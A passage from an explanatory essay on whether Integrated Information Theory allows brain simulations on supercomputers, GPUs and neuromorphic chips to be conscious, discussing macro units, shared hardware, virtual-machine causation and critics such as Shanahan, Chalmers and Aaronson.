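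According to GeekWire, Fugaku needed up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. At that rate, a time step of a tenth of a millisecond, a common choice in such simulations, would take up to 3.2 milliseconds. Fugaku's processors run at roughly two billion clock ticks per second, so each step would take up to 6.4 million ticks, compared with the eight updates that the 117-unit computer needs. Marshall and colleagues suggest that if the brain's units are minicolumns, narrow columns of neurons in the cortex, they might update about every 30 milliseconds. One such update would take Fugaku up to about a second, and the simulated unit's constituents would have to stay the same for up to about two billion ticks.

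Even with almost enough cores, neurons still share hardware, because the 62 or so neurons on each node use the same connection to exchange signals with other nodes.

In CerebroSim, each core handles about 7,700 neurons and nine million synapses. At ten steps per simulated millisecond, each core would make about 77,000 neuron updates per simulated millisecond. The program assigns each neuron to one thread, a sequence of instructions that runs on a core, so that two threads never write to the same neuron at once. Each simulated neuron therefore has a definite place in the hardware, which it shares with thousands of others.

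Spikes, the brief pulses neurons use to signal one another, share even more of the hardware. Feng and colleagues report that each message goes to about 19,000 other processes on average. The program packs messages bound for the same next stop into one packet, and relay processes unpack the packets and regroup the messages. A spike can therefore pass through processors that hold thousands of unrelated neurons, and under the rules, those processors cannot carry the effects of all those neurons.

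Most of these spikes also take effect late, because the model imitates the time real spikes need to travel. The average delay is about 76 steps and the longest is 354, so an experimenter who set a neuron and looked one step later would see no effect on most of its distant targets. The critic can lengthen the macro update to 30 milliseconds, which would cover nearly all the delays at ten steps per millisecond, but the spikes would spend that time in queues that many neurons share.

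CerebroSim can also save memory in a way that could matter under IIT. Normally, a simulator stores a list of each neuron's outgoing synapses. Only that neuron's effects depend on the list, so an analyst could assign the memory cells that hold it to the neuron as background. In a test on 144 nodes, Feng and colleagues did without these lists. Whenever a neuron fired, the program recalculated its targets, connection strengths and delays from a seed, and memory use fell to 21.8% of the baseline. The simulated network is the same with either method, but recalculated synapses have no memory cells of their own and exist only briefly, in registers that the core uses for all its neurons.

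Neither the mouse nor the human-scale simulation copies one individual's brain neuron by neuron, and both leave out learning. CerebroSim estimates from brain scans how strongly small regions connect, then generates the individual synapses at random. Even if its hardware passed every test, it would reproduce the causal structure of this model, not of any person's brain.

### Graphics processors

A GPU has many narrow arithmetic circuits, called lanes. The GPUs that Golosio and colleagues used have roughly seven to eight thousand lanes each, so each lane handles about thirty neurons. It still updates them one at a time, so the conclusion about a single core also applies to each lane.

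If a future GPU had a lane for every neuron, each neuron would have its own arithmetic unit and registers, which would remove the worst of the sharing. But a GPU's scheduler usually gives the same instruction to 32 lanes at once. If one of the 32 neurons fires and the others do not, the scheduler runs the instructions for firing while the other lanes wait. The scheduler therefore responds to all 32 neurons, and when the analyst assigns it to one of them, noise replaces its input from the other 31. The lanes also exchange spikes through shared memory. The chip would probably still break the rule against shared parts, though at fewer points than an ordinary processor does.

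Some parts of these simulations belong to only one neuron. When a neuron has targets on another GPU, the software of Golosio and colleagues gives it an "image neuron" there. This is only an index entry, with no voltage, that points to the right list of connections. An analyst could assign it to the original neuron as background, since it carries no other neuron's effects. But the circuits that read the entry and deliver the spike are still shared among neurons.

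Neurons can be assigned to chips for convenience. Golosio and colleagues ran a model of 32 visual areas of a monkey's cortex, with 4.13 million neurons, on 32 GPUs, one area per GPU. On GPUs with more memory, they could fit the same model onto as few as eight. Under IIT, such a change could in principle alter which complexes exist in the hardware, even though the simulated cortex behaves the same way. But if shared lanes and memory already rule out every system of simulated neurons as a complex, the change makes no difference to the verdict on the simulated cortex.

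### Brain-like chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate features of nervous systems, such as many small processing elements that work in parallel and communicate by spikes. In their 2025 proposal *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, Marshall and colleagues write that these designs lack the bottlenecks of conventional computers. This is more true of some designs than others.

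IBM's TrueNorth and Intel's Loihi are digital chips with many cores, and they put memory next to the circuits that use it. Within a core, though, the same circuit updates many neurons in turn. TrueNorth has 4,096 cores with 256 neurons each, about a million in all, so it has thousands of small bottlenecks where a conventional computer has one large one. If each core's update circuit can belong to only one neuron, the other 255 receive only noise in the corrected table, and the rules would allow at most 4,096 neuron-like units on the chip.

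BrainScaleS, an analogue system developed at Heidelberg University, has a physical circuit for each neuron. The neuron's voltage is a real voltage on a capacitor. Incoming signals add to it, it leaks away over time, and when it crosses a threshold, the circuit emits a spike and resets it. Because the voltage and the threshold circuit affect each other, the neuron's parts have a good chance of having a φs above zero together, although only a calculation could show whether a smaller group of them has a higher φs. Incoming signals combine at the receiving neuron, as the rules require, and thermal noise supplies the alternatives that the revised measure needs.

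BrainScaleS probably comes close to passing the test for individual neurons but fails where they connect, because the connections share wires. A spike leaves its neuron as a digital packet containing the neuron's address, and packets from many neurons travel over the same lines. Engineers share the lines because spikes are brief and a separate wire for every connection would take up too much space. Under IIT's rules, a shared line can carry only one neuron's effects, so it causes the same problem as the shared gate in the two-neuron machine. A chip with separate wires as well as separate neurons would avoid both kinds of sharing.

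An analogue chip is also hard to describe in IIT's mathematics, which starts from elements with two states. A voltage varies continuously, so the analyst would have to divide its range into levels or look for finer two-state elements. Until researchers agree on a method, even a small analogue chip has no standard transition table from which to calculate φs.

### Whether a common clock breaks the match

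A digital chip could have a separate circuit and separate wires for every neuron and still run on one clock. The clock would affect all the neurons but carry no signals between them. A clocked version of the machine with two gates shows how the 2026 rules would apply to such a chip. Its clock alternates between off and on, and each cell takes its gate's output only while the clock is on.

Suppose the clock is off when an experimenter sets the cells. At the first update, each cell's gate reads the other cell, and the clock comes on. At the second, each cell takes the value its gate has read. The analyst can assign the clock to X. The noising step does not disturb the clock, because the clock responds only to itself. Y's cell still responds to the clock when Y is the receiving unit. The corrected table is therefore the same as without the clock, and the pair's φs is again 1.67 if the cells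 qualify as units. On a real chip, the analyst could also assign to X all the amplifiers that distribute the clock signal, since no neuron's signal passes through them.

A common clock is therefore not a forbidden shared part, as long as the elements it drives are constituents of their neurons. If it also drives background elements that belong to Y, those elements receive noise instead of the clock signal.

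The clock makes the match depend on timing. If the experimenter sets the cells while the clock is on, the cells immediately take the values already at the gates, so the new settings have no effect on the pair's state two updates later. The pair then has a φs of zero at every other update.

The length of the clock cycle is another problem, because real clocks leave time for signals to pass through many gates. If X's cell takes a new value only at the fourth update, Y loses its influence, because the published equations do not let Y's cell hold a value while it waits, as the shared-gate machine showed. Unless amended, the equations might also exclude real neurons, because a spike takes a great many molecular steps to travel along a nerve fibre. The equations would keep the spike's effect only if the analyst treated the fibre as part of the neuron's background.

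### The proposal to test neuromorphic systems

Marshall and colleagues propose to replace these inferences with calculations. They would first model a neuromorphic computer and program it to reproduce the behaviour of a small target system, as they did with the 117-unit computer. Then they would search for the model's complexes at every grain, work out their cause-effect structures and compare them with the target's. They name BrainScaleS as a platform for such simulations.

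The transition table should be easier to obtain for a machine than for a brain, since it follows from the machine's design. Calculating φs from the table is harder than it was for the 117-unit computer, because the shortcuts used there depended on that computer's bottlenecks. Marshall and colleagues plan either to examine only the most promising states and cuts, or to sample states and cuts and report φs with a margin of error. They would test these methods on small networks with known φs to learn how the error grows with size.

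They describe three possible outcomes:

1. The neuromorphic system has no cause-effect structure worth speaking of.
2. It has a rich structure that is unrelated to what it simulates.
3. It has a rich structure that resembles the target's.

The proposal gives no φ values for any neuromorphic system. Judging by the designs, a chip that updates many neurons with one circuit seems likely to produce the first outcome. Only a chip with separate neurons and separate wires seems likely to produce the third.

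An analogue chip could produce a rich structure unrelated to the target's, because its circuits remain in place whatever it simulates. A BrainScaleS-2 chip has 512 neuron circuits, so simulating a four-neuron target leaves 508 idle. Under IIT, idle neurons still count if they could fire. If these circuits remain connected, the complex might include many of them, and its structure would then reflect the chip's wiring more than the target's. Such a chip could be conscious under IIT, but the simulation would not determine what its experience was like.

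### Merging the circuits one at a time

An older thought experiment helps connect the chip with separate circuits to the conventional computer. In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan adapts an argument that the philosopher David Chalmers made popular. Tiny robots replace the neurons in a person's brain one at a time, each with a digital device that sends the same signals in response to the same inputs. The person's behaviour never changes. Shanahan asks whether consciousness vanishes suddenly at some point, fades gradually or persists, and concludes that Tononi and Koch's 2014 position implies gradual fading.

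Under the 2026 rules, whether consciousness persists as devices replace neurons depends on what is inside the devices. If each device qualifies as a unit and the devices together have the same transition table as the neurons, the cause-effect structure stays the same and consciousness persists. An ordinary microprocessor probably fails as a unit, so the complex would shrink with each replacement.

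Even if all the devices qualify, an engineer still has to merge their circuits to get a conventional computer. In the first merger, one circuit that runs twice as fast replaces two, updating neuron X and then neuron Y. The stored states of X and Y stay separate, and every neuron in the system does exactly what it did before.

If the merged circuit becomes a constituent of X, Y receives only noise, and any system that includes Y has a φs of zero. Y therefore has to become part of the background. The analyst could instead combine X and Y into one macro unit, but that unit would have only two states. Either way, the system has at least one unit fewer.

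Losing a unit can have a large effect on the structure. Each merger roughly halves the maximum number of distinctions. In a four-unit system like PQRS, the first merger lowers that maximum from 15 to 7, and the maximum number of relations from 32,767 to 127. The actual numbers could fall by more or less, but these limits suggest that the decline could be much steeper than Shanahan's word "gradual" implies.

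The large complex could also cease to exist in a single step, if a merger left a smaller group of parts with a higher φs than the complex. Predicting which merger would do this requires calculating φs for the systems involved.

Marshall and colleagues do not expect the cerebellum to be part of the brain's main complex, although it contains more neurons than the cortex. In CerebroSim's model, about 70 billion of the 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, the brainstem and other regions outside the cortex. If none of those neurons belongs to the complex, an engineer could merge most of the brain's circuits without changing the experience.

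IIT therefore implies that merging circuits can reduce or end an experience without changing what the neurons do or what the person says. Shanahan regards this kind of result as a serious problem for the theory. In his version of the thought experiment, the subject is Tononi, and his digital neurons can be switched on and off. Experimenters torture him while the digital neurons are running, wipe his memory of it and then restore his biological neurons. If the digital version felt nothing, Tononi could accept $10,000 to repeat the procedure without suffering, but Shanahan doubts that even a committed supporter of IIT would agree to it.

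Refusing the money would not show that IIT is wrong, since someone who was 90% sure of the theory would still have good reason to refuse. Shanahan's argument about self-knowledge is stronger. He points out that a brain's Φ plays no part in causing the person to claim to be conscious, so the biological and digital versions make the same claim for functionally equivalent reasons. But he concedes that functionalism has a similar problem, because people have no access to their brains' functional organisation either.

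The mergers make the disagreement more precise than replacing neurons does. IIT's proponents can accept that a brain made of separate digital devices is conscious, so they cannot object that the devices are digital or designed. They have to say that it matters whether two neurons use separate circuits or share one at different times.

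## Whether the states of a virtual machine are real causes

When one circuit updates two simulated neurons in turn, the neurons stay distinct in the program, but the hardware has no separate mechanism for each. The neurons are parts of a virtual machine, a machine defined by software. For example, a laptop can run an emulator of an old games console. The laptop contains no physical console, but a player can save the console's state, alter the number in one of its registers and see the game change. The virtual register is a pattern in the laptop's hardware that may move from one set of memory cells to another.

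A brain simulation is a virtual machine whose parts are neurons. People who deny that it could be conscious often say that its neurons are only virtual. This can mean either that the states of a virtual machine have no causal power and are merely descriptions of what the hardware is doing, or that they have causal power but do not form a single irreducible system. IIT's proponents need only the claim about irreducibility, though some of their best-known arguments sound like a denial that software does anything.

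### A simulated star

Tononi and Koch argued that a computer simulating a conscious brain will not be conscious, just as a computer simulating a giant star does not bend space-time around itself. In their view, the brain is real, but the simulation and any value of Φ that belongs to it are virtual.

A laptop could calculate that PQRS has a Φ of 391.25, and the calculation would not give the laptop that Φ. But the comparison with a simulated star is weaker than it looks, because mass and integrated information are different kinds of property. A computer simulating a star lacks the star's mass, whereas a computer can have the transition table from which integrated information follows. When an experimenter sets the four data registers of the 117-unit computer and reads them eight updates later, real memory cells have responded to one another, so at that time scale the computer has the dependence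 among P, Q, R and S and doesn't merely represent it.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* raises a similar objection to an older comparison by the philosopher John Searle, who pointed out that a simulated hurricane leaves the computer dry. A simulated hurricane has no water in it, but a simulated calculator really does add. Whether a simulation preserves something depends on the level of description at which that thing exists, so the hurricane comparison assumes an answer about consciousness. For IIT, the relevant level is causal structure, which is more abstract than wetness and less abstract than addition, so neither the hurricane nor the calculator is a close enough match to settle the case. Any device that gives the right sums is adding, but two devices can give the same sums and have different causal structures.

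Tononi and Koch used the star comparison but also called for an analysis of the computer's physical parts. The critic can accept this, since a group of physical parts is physical too. The star comparison is a good reason not to credit a program with integrated information apart from any machine, but it does not bear on whether simulated neurons are macro units of the machine that runs them.

### Whether an aggregate can cause anything

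*Only what exists can cause* has a more ambitious argument, which runs in four steps:

1. Only a complex exists for itself, or absolutely. Everything else, including bodies, rocks and computers, exists only relative to a conscious observer.
2. Only what exists absolutely can properly cause anything.
3. The 117-unit computer has a φs of zero as a whole and is an aggregate of tiny complexes.
4. The computer therefore does not exist as one thing and cannot cause as one thing.

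The essay's phrase for what happens inside the computer is "dust causing dust".

The essay's argument is compatible with software having causal power, as long as that power does not belong to a single entity that exists for itself. In the essay's example, a rock rolls down a hill and crashes into an empty car. Neither is a complex, so the rock is only an "extrinsic" cause and the damage only an "extrinsic" effect, but according to the essay it is still meaningful to say that the rock caused the crash. A program that lands an aircraft would be a cause in the same sense.

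The argument is circular as an objection to coarse-graining, because its third step relies on the result for individual gates. If the simulated neurons qualified as units, and together had a higher φs than every overlapping system, they would be a complex. The same reasoning would then imply that the simulated brain exists and causes things, while its gates do not. The essay draws the same conclusion about people: "I exist and cause—not my neurons." An analyst must therefore find the complexes before using the principle that only what exists can cause to decide between hardware and software.

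The essay also rejects the most common argument that software has no causal power of its own. The argument is that the transistors determine everything the computer does next, so nothing is left for the program to cause. Philosophers make the same argument about brains, where the neurons, or ultimately the atoms, seem to leave nothing for the mind to cause. The essay replies that someone who knew the state of every molecule could predict what the neurons would do, but IIT's analysis may still find that the causes are strongest at the level of neurons. Proponents of IIT who defend neurons in this way can't dismiss a program just because the transistors determine what the computer does.

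*Integrated Information is not Causation* (Sánchez-Cañizares, 2023) discusses a thought experiment that Grasso and other proponents of IIT had used to argue for causes above the lowest level. An imaginary frog has two central neurons. One fires when there is prey on the left, and the other when there is prey on the right. When a large predator appears, both fire, making the frog leap over it. Grasso and the others hold that the pair of neurons is then a cause in its own right. Two frogs with one neuron each, sitting side by side, would also escape, but their escapes would have two separate causes.

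Sánchez-Cañizares replies that a reductionist can explain the difference by the neurons and the particular way they interact, without counting the pair as an additional cause. This is reasonable, but IIT's proponents can't use it against software, because if the lowest-level parts and their interactions are the only causes, neither neurons nor virtual machines have causal power.

### Changing a state to change the outcome

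On the interventionist view of causation, a state is a cause if changing it changes what happens next. Sánchez-Cañizares notes that IIT's proponents rely on this view themselves. *Only what exists can cause* uses dominoes to explain how causation differs from prediction. A single event sets two identical rows of dominoes falling. Each fall in one row predicts the next fall in both rows, but causes only the next fall in its own row. Holding a domino still would stop its row but not the other.

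The data registers pass this test, because flipping Q′ at the start of a cycle changes their next states just as flipping Q would change the next states of PQRS. So the states of a virtual machine can have causal power in the sense that IIT uses.

The philosopher Chalmers, whose neuron-replacement argument Shanahan adapted, reaches a similar result by asking when a physical system carries out a computation. He had to solve the problem, described in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025), that an observer with enough freedom in labelling can match the successive states of a rock to any computation. The usual solution, which Kanai and Ma adopt, is to require the match to hold for every possible state.

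Chalmers also distinguishes two levels of description, which Hanson and Walker (2020) explain in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*. A finite-state automaton is a list of overall states and the order in which they follow one another. A combinatorial-state automaton divides each overall state into the states of several parts, so it also specifies how each part's next state depends on the others. A conventional computer can meet this stricter standard, as the data registers do for PQRS.

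According to Campero and colleagues, the philosopher Klein objects to the whole approach on the grounds that computation depends on what would have happened in other circumstances, while consciousness presumably depends only on what does happen. This objection would also count against IIT, since φs depends on how a system would behave in states it is not in.

A defender of software can also point out that a virtual machine's level of description is closed, meaning that hardware details would not improve a prediction of its next state. This is why programmers can ignore transistors. Suppose someone knows which program the 117-unit computer is running and the states of the four data registers at the start of a cycle. Learning the states of the other gates would not help them predict what the registers will hold eight updates later.

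A level can be closed without being integrated, however. The self-flipping pair is closed, because its units' present states determine their next ones, but its φs is zero. Under IIT, a system is integrated only if cutting it would reduce its causal power, and closure does not require this.

Closure can even conflict with IIT's rules about units. If a simulated neuron's voltage can take many values, the closed description uses the exact voltage, but IIT's two-state rule requires the analyst to discard it. A critic who argues from closure would then be defending a description that IIT does not allow.

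### One machine in two circuits

Hanson and Walker designed two circuits to show how integration can differ when the computation does not. Each circuit controls a tollbooth that lifts its barrier after receiving eight quarters. To keep count, the circuit steps through eight internal states, A to H, and stores the current one in three flip-flops, components that hold one bit each. The circuits use different three-bit codes for the eight states:

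| State | Code in the integrated circuit | Code in the one-way circuit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 000 | 000 |
| B | 110 | 100 |
| C | 010 | 010 |
| D | 101 | 110 |
| E | 111 | 001 |
| F | 011 | 101 |
| G | 001 | 011 |
| H | 100 | 111 |

Hanson and Walker assigned the codes for the integrated circuit at random. Its flip-flops depend on one another in both directions, and its Φ is above zero in every state. The one-way circuit is an ordinary binary counter with its digits written in reverse. Its first flip-flop changes with every quarter, regardless of the states of the others. The second depends on the first and itself, and the third on all three. No later flip-flop affects an earlier one, so Φ is zero.

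Hanson and Walker argue that researchers judge whether someone is conscious by what the person says and does, and by that standard the two tollbooths are alike, so IIT must be wrong about at least one of them. Judging by the circuit instead, they add, would test the theory's prediction against itself. Tononi and Koch answer such worries by proposing to test the theory on healthy people, whose reports are trustworthy, and then extrapolate to machines. Hanson and Walker would reply that those tests also rely on behaviour. If they are right, IIT fails regardless of what coarse-graining can recover.

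They understate the difference between the two circuits by describing it as a mere change of binary labels. The circuits have different wiring and respond differently to the same intervention. When the integrated circuit is in state C, the next quarter turns its first flip-flop on. Switching on the third flip-flop beforehand puts the circuit in state F, and the next quarter then leaves the first flip-flop off. In the one-way circuit, changing the third flip-flop never affects the first.

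The tollbooths also provide a small test of what causal powers a virtual machine can get from its hardware. An observer can use the table to read the one-way circuit as if it were the integrated one, assigning each state three virtual bits from the integrated circuit's code. In state C, the virtual bits are 010. To switch on the third virtual bit alone, an experimenter has to move the circuit from C to F, which means flipping all three physical flip-flops, from 010 to 101. After the next quarter, the first virtual bit is off, whereas it would have been on without the intervention. By the interventionist test, the third virtual bit therefore affects the first.

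Under IIT's 2026 conditions, these virtual bits do not qualify as units. Each depends on all three flip-flops, so each would need all three as constituents, but a flip-flop may belong to only one macro unit. Without this rule, an analyst could choose freely among the 40,320 ways to assign the eight codes to the eight states and keep the highest result. Every three-bit machine that steps through eight states in a loop would then have the same Φ, whatever its wiring. Hanson and Walker might welcome this outcome, since they want a measure that stays the same for all such machines, but IIT would no longer be a theory about physical causes.

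The data registers of the 117-unit computer are much better candidates for real causes than these virtual bits. Each simulated gate has its own register, and an experimenter can change P by flipping a single memory cell. The registers have no constituents in common, but they do share the machinery that carries their effects, so a different rule, the one against shared carriers, excludes them.

Hanson and Walker also hold that IIT must give the same Φ to any two circuits that implement the same combinatorial-state automaton, whichever gates they use. PQRS and the 117-unit computer seem to be a counterexample, because the computer's registers implement PQRS part by part, yet no complex among its gates has a Φ above 6. Hanson and Walker's claim holds only if the parts named in the automaton are the units IIT would choose. They treated the three flip-flops as the units and left the clock and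 the connecting gates out of the calculation. A critic wants to treat the registers as the units in the same way, but whether IIT permits this is disputed.

### Neurons have intermediaries too

Campero and colleagues report that Chalmers publicly asked IIT's supporters to explain why a von Neumann machine, a conventional computer that runs a stored program, could not be conscious. Such a machine can implement systems with Φ above zero, and applying IIT requires searching every level of description, so it is unclear why the computer would not have the same Φ as the system it implements.

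This is the shortest form of the case for coarse-graining, and it comes from one of the best-known philosophers of mind. But asking for an explanation is weaker than predicting that coarse-graining will overturn IIT's verdict, or that it is the most likely way to do so. Other critics focus on different objections. Cerullo (2015), in *The Problem with Phi*, disputes IIT's axioms and its evidence, and does not discuss coarse-graining.

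Campero and colleagues answer Chalmers's question by saying that Φ is low at every level of abstraction, because physical components such as the serial processor mediate even the virtual system's effects. They give no calculation to support this, and it is not quite accurate. The four registers, described by their own transition table, would have a Φ of 391.25, which is not low. If IIT's proponents are right, their rules exclude that description before anyone calculates its Φ.

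Acting through intermediaries can't be enough to disqualify a unit, because that would also disqualify real neurons. One neuron affects another by releasing molecules that cross a gap and open channels in the other cell's membrane, and any large unit likewise acts through smaller parts. The objection has to be that simulated neurons act through *shared* intermediaries, which is the form it takes in the 2026 conditions.

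If IIT's proponents accept biological neurons as possible macro units, they must therefore give simulated neurons the same test. They can't reject simulated neurons for being virtual, for being made of smaller parts or for acting through other components. But they can consistently accept biological neurons and reject simulated ones if only the biological ones pass.

The same test could also be a problem for brains. Some of the brain's chemical signals, such as dopamine, spread through the fluid between cells and reach many neurons at once. A small volume of that fluid can carry molecules from two neurons in turn, much as a shared gate carries two neurons' signals. If the analyst assigns that volume to one neuron, noise replaces the other neuron's influence through it. Most fast signals pass between two particular neurons at a synapse, so a brain would probably keep far more of its transition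 table than a conventional computer would. Still, IIT's proponents would have to accept losing some influences that neuroscientists regard as real.

### Whether sharing a part counts a cause twice

Tononi and Koch made an early version of the proponents' argument against double counting, applying it to complexes. They argued that if a mechanism makes a certain difference within one complex, it cannot make the same difference again as part of an overlapping complex, because that would count the difference more than once.

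*Only what exists can cause* derives this from a principle it calls "no free existence". The derivation combines three ideas:

- Among the candidates that compete for the same parts, the one that exists is the one that would exist most.
- There must be a reason why an entity is the one it is and not another.
- Two candidates with all the same properties are one and the same entity.

The essay concludes that one unit can support the causal power of only one entity, since otherwise causal power would multiply with nothing added. It compares this limit to conservation principles in physics. A footnote applies the same limit within a complex, where a background element may carry the effects of only one unit.

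That extension is the weakest part of the argument. The three ideas concern which entities exist, and a background element is not part of any entity under assessment. IIT also allows two separate complexes to depend on the same background element. If using an element twice creates causal power from nothing, it is hard to see why it should matter whether the two units that use it belong to the same complex. Proponents can reply that the effects of two units in one complex go into a single total, which double use would inflate, whereas nobody adds up the effects of two separate complexes. But this reply, too, is weaker when a gate carries the two signals at different times.

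Ordinary reasoning about causes has no such rule. Suppose a single letter carrier delivers the letters that two friends write to each other. If either friend writes something different, the reply changes. Nobody would assign the carrier to one friend and conclude that the other has no influence. IIT's proponents can reply that the two friends are not a single conscious entity, and that the rule is about what can be a single entity. But then they have to support the rule with IIT's account of experience, not just with the general idea that causes should count only once.

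The relevant part of that account is exclusion, the claim that every experience has definite borders, which Cerullo thinks is weak. He accepts that people have one experience at a time, but argues that IIT stretches this observation into a claim about which physical systems can be conscious. He cites the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who objects that, under exclusion, a person would immediately cease to be conscious as a separate subject if a tiny conscious organism became part of their brain and the brain and organism together formed a larger conscious entity. Schwitzgebel regards exclusion as an ad hoc repair that keeps IIT from attributing consciousness to entities such as the United States. Cerullo adds that exclusion seems untestable, because nobody could tell whether they were part of a larger conscious entity.

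The case of the United States shows why IIT needs an exclusion principle. Without one, every pair of people in conversation would form a third mind, since they affect each other and so have a Φ above zero. But a principle that prevents overlapping minds does not obviously forbid two neurons in one mind from using the same wire at different times. The ban on overlapping constituents has good independent support, from the tollbooths among other cases, but there is much less for the ban on shared carriers, which is the one that excludes the data registers.

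### Critics who would change the theory

Some critics think IIT should not make consciousness depend on hardware. In a 2014 comment on his blog post *Integrated Information Theory: Virgil Griffith opines*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that if a high Φ is necessary for consciousness, a brain simulation on a two-dimensional grid of logic gates might be conscious, while the same simulation on a Turing machine with a one-dimensional tape certainly would not be. He found it bizarre that consciousness could depend on what looks to a computer scientist like an unimportant detail. He said he could accept the result if IIT's successes elsewhere forced him to, but he did not think they did.

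Cerullo makes the same objection with a version of the neuron-replacement argument. Tiny robots take over the neurons' outputs, while a conventional computer does the calculations and sends them the results by radio. Behaviour stays the same, but according to Cerullo, IIT would assign the hybrid a Φ of zero. Φ would be zero if the robots only receive commands, because influence then runs one way. But if they also report the signals they pick up, influence loops through the robots and the computer, and Φ is not necessarily zero. Cerullo also has the computer run a program with no feedback, so his example changes both the hardware and the feedback. A test of whether virtual neurons can be units would have to keep the brain's feedback and change only the hardware.

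A reader named Phil suggested to Aaronson that one could calculate Φ from the abstract states of the program. For a simulation of a whole brain, Phil thought the right level was obviously the activity of the simulated neurons, in which case the simulation might be as conscious as the brain. He knew that Tononi disagreed, and wanted to keep the idea of integrated information without Tononi's version of it.

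Aaronson took Tononi's side. A single computation has many correct descriptions, in terms of electrons, transistors, machine instructions, lines of code or pure mathematics, and he saw no reason why Φ should be the same for all of them. If theorists could choose the description, IIT would no longer make clear predictions. Another reader, Erik, replied that work from Tononi's laboratory had shown how to find the scale at which a system's causal relations are strongest, so the system's causal structure would determine the choice. IIT takes this approach when it searches for the grain with the highest φs. This rule answers Aaronson's worry, but it also lets the critic propose simulated neurons as units, so IIT's proponents need the conditions on macro units to exclude them.

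*From cacophony to hierarchy* sketches a theory along Phil's lines. It would keep IIT's link between consciousness and integrated causal structure but apply it to the "virtual causal topology" of an abstract machine, meaning the pattern of influence among the machine's parts as the software defines them. Any hardware running the machine would then have the same experience. Under this theory, a brain simulation could be conscious without meeting any condition on macro units.

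*From cacophony to hierarchy* holds that the 117-unit computer only matches the outputs of PQRS and has a different algorithmic structure, so the two are not computationally equivalent. This implies that the computer might lack the structure of PQRS even under the software version of IIT. But the computer's registers match every gate in PQRS, not only its outputs, so by Chalmers's standard they implement PQRS. An engineer reading the program would instead describe a machine that consults a table. Both descriptions are correct, so a theory that assigns experiences to abstract machines needs a rule for deciding which of the two machines the computer is running.
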